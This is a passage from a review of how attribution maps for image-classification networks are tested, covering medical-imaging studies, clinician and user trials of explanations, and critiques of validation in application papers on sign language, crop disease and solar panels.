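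Small evaluations of single networks have given widely varying results. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* reports an average IoU of 0.82 between class activation maps and doctors' markings, but on only 20 X-rays. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a single radiologist judged 150 maps from a three-dimensional convolutional network and found that 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion and none pointed to the lesion's core. These maps were a baseline for the paper's own transformer.

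### Retinal photographs and scans

*Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* (Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues, 2020) applied ten attribution methods to three convolutional networks that grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Two specialists had outlined four kinds of lesion in the test photographs. The researchers laid a 10 × 10 grid over each photograph and compared the 15 cells that each heatmap ranked highest with the 15 that contained most of the lesions. A random heatmap would match about 15% of the cells.

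On 54 photographs, the average match ranged from 21% to 51%, with the highest for Grad-CAM with VGG16 (95% confidence interval 46–55%). Van Craenendonck and colleagues had chosen the Grad-CAM layer by trying every layer on these photographs, but the match was still 48% on 27 others. VGG16 was not the best of the three networks at grading, although the differences were small. The best method also depended on the lesion. Guided backpropagation with ResNet-50 worked best for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that made up 1% of the outlined pixels. The researchers had given each of those pixels about 47 times the weight of a haemorrhage pixel so that microaneurysms would count, and a different weighting could have changed the overall ranking.

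In one photograph, the map left out a large haemorrhage. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the network's task was to grade the severity of the disease, not to find every lesion. If a dozen other lesions were enough to determine the grade, the haemorrhage may not have affected the output, in which case a faithful map would leave it unmarked.

Clinicians can also rate maps instead of drawing outlines. Singh, Balaji and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis*, studied optical coherence tomography, which uses near-infrared light to image cross-sections of the retina. Fourteen clinicians rated maps that 13 methods produced for the same convolutional network. They preferred Deep Taylor, with a median rating of 3.85 out of 5, followed by guided backpropagation and SHAP.

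Sixt and colleagues found that some versions of LRP produce maps that hardly depend on the class. Deep Taylor is closely related to those versions, and guided backpropagation has the same defect. Deep Taylor and guided backpropagation both show the layers and edges in a scan sharply, which clinicians may have found convincing for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

*Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* (Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study of a transformer. On a five-point scale, 21 specialists rated how well the highlighted areas agreed with the model's diagnosis. The team's own method, TRAST, received the highest ratings, ahead of Grad-CAM++. TRAST compares the model's internal description of each patch with that of the whole scan and marks the patches that differ most. It does not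 use the class score, so it would produce the same map for any of the six diagnoses. Its maps probably looked convincing because the part of a retinal scan that stands out is often diseased.

Before the specialists saw any maps, an ophthalmologist and an AI specialist screened 100 maps per method and removed the methods whose maps looked poor or anatomically implausible. This could remove the most useful evidence. If the model had relied on a mark at the edge of the scan, the faithful maps would have looked implausible. Maliagkani and colleagues caution that the ratings reflect clinical plausibility rather than how the model works.

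### What a match or a mismatch can mean

When a map of a pneumonia prediction marks the patient's shoulder, the network may have used a hospital's metal token there, in which case the map is correct but the network relied on the wrong evidence. The network may instead have used the lung, and the map misplaced the evidence, as Grad-CAM did in the two-position example. The overlap score is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a test that alters the image.

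An expert's marking and a map sometimes differ through no fault in the network or the map, because the two were made to answer different questions, like those that Elisha and colleagues distinguish for the husky. A radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, whereas a contrastive map might show why the network predicted pneumonia rather than heart failure. If both diseases can cloud the same part of the lung, a faithful map of that contrast could omit much of what the radiologist outlined.

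A map that matches the experts' markings is no easier to interpret than one that doesn't. Arun and colleagues also computed maps from networks with random weights. On the pneumonia X-rays, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients matched the experts' boxes about as well with random weights as with trained ones, and SmoothGrad matched them better with random weights. So these three methods' agreement with the experts did not come from what the network had learned. But training improved the agreement for the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI.

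XRAI matched the experts best but failed a randomisation test, because its maps changed too little as the weights became random. The test had an unusual standard. A method passed if its original and randomised maps differed at least as much as its maps of two different patients. Guided backpropagation passed, although it had failed in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues. Chest X-rays look alike, so maps of different patients may also be similar, which would make the test easier to pass.

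Arun and colleagues also tested whether maps stay similar when a network is retrained. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, XRAI scored 0.64 for pneumothorax and 0.84 for pneumonia, while SmoothGrad scored 0.18 and 0.27. Low repeatability would concern a clinic that updates its software, but two training runs can learn different cues, and faithful maps should then differ. XRAI's high scores are not clearly a strength, because its segments come from the image and would be similar for any network.

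### Effects on trust

Trials with users measure how explanations affect people, and trust is the easiest thing to change. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training pictures were in snow and none of the huskies were, so it learned to recognise snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, first without LIME maps and then with them.

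| Response | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps directed the students' attention to the snow. But no comparison group saw the pictures a second time without maps, and some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The trial also didn't include a good classifier, so we cannot tell whether the maps made students better at judging classifiers or just more suspicious of them. The snow was an ideal cue for a map because it was visible, confined to one area and easy to name.

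Explanations can also raise trust without improving decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had 116 dermatologists distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, first unaided, then with a network's predictions, and finally with both predictions and explanations. The explanations named features that dermatologists use in diagnosis and showed where they were. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from about 66% to 72% with the predictions and to 73% when explanations were added. The second increase was not statistically significant, but the dermatologists' confidence and trust rose significantly. Since the phases always came in the same order, growing familiarity with the task or the system may explain part of these increases.

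In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues found that explanations often made people trust predictions even when they were wrong. They tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, on nearly 1,000 online participants. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. The explanations did not differ enough between right and wrong predictions for participants to tell the two apart reliably.

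### Accuracy when the model is usually right

A network that is usually right will improve many people's decisions without any explanation, so a fair test of an explanation compares prediction alone with prediction plus explanation. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Ten ophthalmologists graded photographs from a set of 1,796 under three conditions: unaided, with the network's predicted grades, and with both those grades and an Integrated Gradients map.

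Without help, the ophthalmologists recognised 79.4% of moderate or worse cases (95% confidence interval 72.3–86.5%). This rose to 87.5% with the grades (85.1–89.9%) and 88.7% with both the grades and the map (84.9–92.5%). Nearly all the benefit came from the grades, and the extra 1.2 points from adding the map are well within the uncertainty. For patients without retinopathy, the ophthalmologists were less accurate with the grades and map than without help (*p* = 0.006). A map usually has a brightest spot even when the retina is healthy, and that spot may have drawn attention to harmless details. Van Craenendonck and colleagues note that the ophthalmologists overdiagnosed less as they gained experience with the maps.

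Later summaries can make the maps sound more useful than they were. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* states that assistance with predictions and maps improved on "the model predictions alone", which a reader could take to mean that the maps helped. In the original study, retina specialists with assistance outperformed the network on its own, which is not evidence that the maps helped.

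Two trials from 2025 found small gains at most. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda and colleagues tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. Balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with predictions alone. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. The dermatologists looked back and forth more when they disagreed with the system, which suggests that disagreement took effort to resolve.

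Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable AI*, asked ten sonographers to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with a model's prediction and 14.3 days when the model also showed similar image parts from known cases. The last improvement was not statistically significant. Some sonographers did worse with the explanations than with the prediction alone, so an average effect near zero may hide benefits for some users and harm to others. The study had too few participants to establish who benefits.

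The type of explanation may also matter. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians simulated advice on chest X-rays. Some saw explanations that marked the relevant area, and others saw a similar X-ray from an earlier case. When the advice was correct, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked area and 85.3% with the similar case. Because the advice was simulated, the result doesn't show whether real attribution maps mark the right areas.

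### Noticing that the model is wrong

When the advice was wrong, the accuracy of the physicians in that trial fell sharply, to 23.6% with the marked area and 26.1% with the similar case, so most of them evidently followed the advice. A marked area shows physicians where to look, which may help them accept correct advice but not help them much in rejecting wrong advice.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of whether maps protect clinicians from a biased network. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see predictions with image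 maps and 231 to see predictions alone. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one with a systematic bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

Without a model, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone (95% interval) | Prediction and map (95% interval) |
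|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The maps should have helped clinicians with the biased model, because they highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. They made a difference of 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore cannot rule out a moderate benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not fully offset the harm from the biased model. About two thirds of the clinicians had not known that such models could be systematically biased, so training might make the maps more useful, but the trial did not test this. It also used written cases, which lack much of the information a clinician could get at the bedside.

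The striking contrast with the wolf and husky study may come from the tasks, which were very different. Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants directly how the classifier worked, showed them ten maps together and chose a cue that anyone can recognise. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians for a diagnosis, one patient at a time. A clinician thinking about a patient may not study a map for signs of bias, and one odd map could also mean the attribution method failed.

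Non-experts do not easily catch a network's mistakes on ordinary photographs either. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users and 11 experts to accept or reject a network's label for an image. Some saw an attribution map, some saw the most similar training images, and some saw only the label and the network's confidence. On ImageNet, the maps helped no more than the similar images. On photographs of dog breeds, people and network together did worse with maps than the network did alone. IoU and pointing accuracy were poor predictors of which maps helped people most, so a designer can infer little about a map's use in a decision from how well it outlines an object.

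### Predicting what a network will do

If an explanation gives people a correct idea of how a network works, they should be able to predict its output on new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested this with 1,150 online participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants first studied a network's predictions, with attribution maps for all but the control group. They then predicted the network's output on new images without seeing any maps.

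Maps helped people when the network relied on the background to tell wolves from huskies, and when it classified leaves by features unfamiliar to untrained people. They did not help people predict a network's mistakes on ImageNet photographs, possibly because a map shows where the evidence is but not what the network detected there. If a network confuses two similar animals, the maps for both may mark the head without showing which detail decided the answer. Scores on deletion tests did not reliably predict which methods would help.

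Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) used a similar test for feature visualisation in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw pictures that strongly activate one feature map of a convolutional network, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the main experiment, ten experts were right 82 ± 4% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92 ± 2% after seeing real photographs. In a second experiment, lay and expert participants who saw only one reference picture were right 65 ± 5% of the time with a synthetic image and 73 ± 4% with a photograph.

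The synthetic images were therefore informative, but the photographs were more informative and much easier to obtain. The photographs may have had an advantage because the test pictures were also photographs, often of similar scenes. A participant could match two photographs of dogs without knowing which part of the dog activates the feature map.

A later experiment by the same group made such matching less useful. In *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues showed people two copies of a photograph, each covered in a different place, and asked which covering would change the unit's response more. People were right 60 ± 3% of the time with no reference pictures, 68 ± 4% with synthetic images and 66–67% with other references, such as real photographs. Synthetic images were therefore no longer worse than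 the other references, though not clearly better. Even with reference pictures, people were wrong about a third of the time, while the researchers could get the exact answer by running the network on both covered copies.

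## How application papers test the explanations they publish

Most published maps come from researchers who add them to papers about a problem in their own field, such as diagnosing a crop disease. Literature surveys give a rough idea of how often anyone checks these explanations, but each survey counts something different.

### What the surveys counted

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method at major conferences over seven years. One in three supported its method only with examples, and one in five tested it with users. These papers were written by inventors of methods, who have more reason than most to show that their methods work. The review did not cover papers by chemists and engineers who apply existing methods.

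Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) surveyed a wider set of papers in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, starting with 18,254 that contained keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 used terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method, and 128 of those reported some kind of study with people, or 0.7% of the total. A search for terms misses studies described in other words, so the true share is probably higher. But even if the search had missed nine studies out of ten, the share would be only 7%. The figure also does not show how many papers included a deletion or randomisation test.

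*Explainable artificial intelligence for spectroscopy data* (Contreras and Bocklitz, 2024) reviews 21 journal articles. Contreras and Bocklitz searched four databases for publications up to June 2023, got 259 results, removed 83 duplicates, and narrowed the rest to 22 articles by reading titles and abstracts. They could not obtain one of these. Of the remaining 21, nine used SHAP, four used class activation maps or Grad-CAM, four used other gradient methods, and three used masking methods similar to LIME. Three plotted the network's internal responses, and one fitted a simpler substitute model. These counts add up to 24 because some papers used several methods.

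Contreras and Bocklitz's literature search required the word "explainable" or "explainability", so it could miss a chemistry paper that called its Grad-CAM map a visualisation. It also accepted "cars", the abbreviation for a kind of Raman spectroscopy, which probably brought in some papers about road vehicles. Their table lists the kind of plot each method produces and how to interpret it, but does not record whether anyone tested the plot. They report that researchers favoured the popular methods because these are easy to use and work with any model. However, class activation mapping needs a particular architecture, and neither ease of use nor compatibility with any model is a reason to believe the resulting map.

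*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers optical images alongside X-rays, ultrasound and other types. The review names five databases and gives an example of its search terms, but it reports no numbers for the selection, so a reader cannot calculate how common any practice is. It also excluded articles without a substantial discussion of explainability. That rule would exclude papers that print one map with little discussion, which are probably the least likely to have tested their maps.

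The survey is mainly a guide to methods, and its formulas need checking against the original papers. Its formula for Score-CAM multiplies each mask by the baseline image instead of the photograph, so with a black baseline every feature map would get the same weight. According to the survey, Grad-CAM++ also captures the contributions of individual pixels more accurately than Grad-CAM. Two recent application papers compared these methods on their own networks.

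### Sign language and crop disease

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) describes a small convolutional network trained to recognise 38 hand signs in photographs. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) uses a nearly identical network to sort photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd into 12 healthy and diseased classes. The papers share two authors and follow the same plan, so they are weak evidence of a wider change in practice.

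Both teams computed Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps from a late layer. They ran deletion and insertion tests on 200 images and measured the average drop in confidence when they multiplied each image by its map. Lower scores are better for deletion and average drop, and higher scores are better for insertion.

| Network | Map or order | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign language | Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | – |
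| Sign language | Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40% |
| Sign language | Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71% |
| Crop disease | Random | 0.225 | 0.902 | – |
| Crop disease | Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 | 61.62% |
| Crop disease | Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 | 41.52% |

For sign language, the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps both beat a random order, and Grad-CAM did better than Grad-CAM++ on every measure. The Grad-CAM++ maps looked sharper and stayed close to the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little more. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the sharper maps are less faithful because the network uses evidence from the whole hand.

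For crops, deleting random pixels lowered the prediction faster than deleting the pixels that either map ranked highest. Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the photograph and the evidence is spread across it, so plenty remains after a compact area is removed. This may be right, but it weakens the paper's claim that the maps show predictions based on diseased tissue. If the network can do without the marked area, knowing where that area is tells us little about what the prediction depends on.

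The random scores suggest another explanation, that deletion used a more damaging fill than a blurred copy, perhaps a constant colour such as black. Both papers describe the tests in terms of a blurred baseline. But if deletion and insertion had both used the same blurred copy, the two random tests would have passed through the same mixtures of sharp and blurred pixels in opposite order, and their scores would be about equal. Instead, random deletion scored 0.211 and random insertion 0.605 for sign language, and 0.225 and 0.902 for crops.

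Random deletion would then have scattered dots over the whole leaf, much like noise. In a separate test by Mandal and colleagues, strong noise reduced the crop network's accuracy to 20%. The random order may have done better in the deletion test because the dots disrupted the network, not because they removed more evidence. A fairer control would delete pixels in the order given by another photograph's map, so that the holes had a similar size and shape but were in the wrong places.

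To their credit, Mandal and colleagues published the unfavourable result, but they then argued that insertion and average drop are more informative for such images and that the maps beat the control on both. The table gives no control for average drop. On insertion, Grad-CAM's lead over the random order is only 0.03, and the control used 50 images instead of 200. The insertion test was also easy. In another experiment, the network had tolerated all but the strongest blur, so a blurred leaf may have been almost enough for the right answer before the test restored any pixels. The result therefore does not establish the paper's claim that the highlighted region is sufficient, since the rest of the leaf was still present, though blurred.

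Both teams also randomized the weights of the final stage and the classifier, after which the Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform. This shows that the maps are not just edge detection, but they could still mark the wrong place.

### A drop of 97.40%

For each image, let *p* be the network's confidence in its prediction and *p′* its confidence in the same class after multiplication by the map. Then

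average drop = 100 × average of max(0, p − p′)/p

A fall in confidence from 0.98 to 0.49 counts as a 50% drop. An average drop of 97.40% means the network lost nearly all its confidence when it received only the parts of the input that the Grad-CAM++ map had marked.

The figure is very close to the drop expected if the network could get no information about the sign from the masked photographs. It would then give the same 38 probabilities every time, and the probability of the original prediction, averaged over equally common signs, would be 1/38, or 2.6%. If the network had been almost certain before masking, the drop would be 97.4%. The agreement to one decimal place may be a coincidence, but the masked images clearly contained little that the network could use, even though the fingers were still partly visible.

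Ahmed and Syfullah attribute the collapse to the loss of context around the fingers. Masking artefacts could also account for much of it. Multiplying an image by the map turns unmarked areas black and dims everything except the point where the map is brightest. A pixel of brightness 0.6 under a map value of 0.3 ends up at 0.18. The training images had varied only slightly in brightness, so the network had never learned to handle such dark ones. A nearly identical network for cropped images was right only 23% of the time when the whole photograph was strongly darkened, even though all the context remained.

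A compact map darkens more of the image than a broad one, so average drop puts Grad-CAM++'s compact maps at a disadvantage even if they rank the pixels equally well. The researchers could give both maps the same set of brightness values while keeping each map's ranking of the pixels. Any remaining difference in average drop would then come from the rankings. They could also fade the unmarked areas into a blurred copy of the image instead of black, and multiply each photograph by another photograph's map as a control.

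The deletion and insertion results also support Grad-CAM, and they avoid this problem because those tests use only the order of the pixels. The tests are less reliable for compact maps, where many pixels may be exactly zero and so have no meaningful order. Grad-CAM++ was probably less faithful than Grad-CAM for the sign-language network, but the 97.40% is weak evidence for this. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Grad-CAM++ did slightly better on deletion in the crop results.

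### Solar panels and retinal scans

Other application papers compare their maps with something other than the network's behaviour. Aksoy (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Transformers and CNNs for Thermal Photovoltaic Fault Detection*, trained two convolutional networks and two transformers on infrared images of solar panels. The best model, a transformer called Swin-Tiny, identified 11 kinds of fault with 73% accuracy. The paper shows XRAI maps of this model for a few correctly classified images of each fault and compares them with a written description of the heat pattern the fault should cause. For instance, a defective cell should produce a round hot spot, and a failed diode a long hot strip.

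Aksoy calls this physics-validated interpretability, but the only check was a visual match with the description, with no heat calculation or measured outline. A hot spot is the most conspicuous thing in such an image and is likely to form one of XRAI's segments, so a plain temperature map might have matched just as well. The expectations were also flexible, since Aksoy attributed the scattered maps for disconnected panels to the many heat paths in such a failure.

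A further problem is that the original pictures can hardly show a crack's path. They measure 40 × 24 pixels, or about 4 × 4 pixels per cell on a common panel of 60 cells. The paper nonetheless states that the maps for cracked panels follow the paths of the cracks.

The comparison produced one mismatch. Dust should cool or warm a panel fairly evenly, but the maps for dirty panels marked the edges or single spots. Aksoy suspects that the model relies on secondary signs of dirt. This may be true, and the mismatch shows that the comparison could fail. However, a method that ranks regions must put some region first, so it cannot show an even change over the whole panel. The model's poor accuracy on dirty panels had already revealed a problem. A direct test would be easy, because the pixel values represent temperature. Cooling a hot strip to the temperature of its surroundings should lower the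 score for a diode fault, and painting the strip onto another panel should raise it.

*On the effects of emulated quantum layers on CNN performance and explainability* (Rubiños Rodríguez, Ottavianelli and colleagues, 2026) compares the SHAP maps of three convolutional networks trained on optical coherence tomography scans of the retina, and also on brain scans. The networks differ in a single layer, which is either a simulated quantum circuit or one of two conventional replacements. One measure marks where the networks' largest absolute SHAP values overlap on a chosen image, and the other compares the distributions of positive SHAP values across many images. The paper reports that all the networks attend to anatomically plausible regions and that their maps agree more as the training set grows.

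This comparison is a suitable way to test whether the quantum layer changes what the network uses. It could expose a fault in only one network, such as reliance on a corner of the scan, but not a fault that the networks share. A shared fault is likely because they have the same convolutional layers and learn from the same images. If a scanner mark predicted the disease, more training data could make all three networks rely on it and bring their maps closer together.

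The anatomy also guarantees some agreement. If two maps each mark a random 10% of a scan, their expected IoU is about 0.05. If the retina fills 30% of the scan and both maps stay inside it but are otherwise random, the IoU rises to 0.20. IoU also ignores signs, so two maps could match perfectly even if the marked areas raise one network's disease score and lower the other's. A good baseline for these scores is the agreement between two copies of the same network trained from different random starts.

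### Weak steps that recur

The most common of these steps is to print a few chosen images, which is a poor way to find occasional faults. Ahmed and Syfullah show maps for eight photographs from their best and worst classes, and all eight maps peak on the hand. But if the network relied on the background in 5% of photographs, a random sample of eight would contain none of those photographs 66% of the time. They would be far more likely to find one if they measured how much of each map falls on the hand in all 1,103 test images and then looked at the images with the lowest values.

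Showing only correct predictions makes the sample even less representative, because it leaves out the images where a shortcut led the network to the wrong class. In the solar-panel study, the model recognised about seven of the 31 dirty panels in the test set, so the maps for this fault explain only those and not the panels it missed. The sign-language and crop papers each also show five misclassified images. In all of these, the maps for the true and predicted classes fell on the same hand or leaf, which both papers interpret as evidence that the network looks in the right place but confuses similar classes. The maps are too coarse to show which finger caused the confusion. A map of the difference between the two class scores would at least address why the network chose one class over the other.

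A paper that relies on one explanation method leaves that method's faults undetected. Aksoy used only XRAI, but Arun and colleagues had found in chest X-ray experiments that XRAI's maps changed too little when the model's weights were randomized. Adding Grad-CAM++ to Grad-CAM helps less than it seems to, because the two can misplace evidence in the same way, so occlusion would be a more independent check.

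Without a control, readers cannot tell whether an explanation scored well because it is good or because the test was easy. The usual control is a random set of pixels, but any smooth or centred map may beat it. The average map of all test images, a map of raw brightness or temperature, and a map from an untrained network are harder to beat and take little extra work.

Even with good controls, authors are wrong to count an explanation's agreement with their expectations as validation. A sign-language network should use the hand to classify signs, but a hand also identifies its owner. In Ahmed and Syfullah's main experiment, photographs of the same people appeared in both the training and test sets, and accuracy was 96.37%. When they retrained the network without six of the 36 signers and tested it on those six, accuracy fell to 85.18%. Training on fewer people may explain some of the drop,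 but Ahmed and Syfullah attribute it to the network's familiarity with individual signers. No map could have revealed this, because the shape of the sign and the shape of the signer's hand occupy the same pixels.
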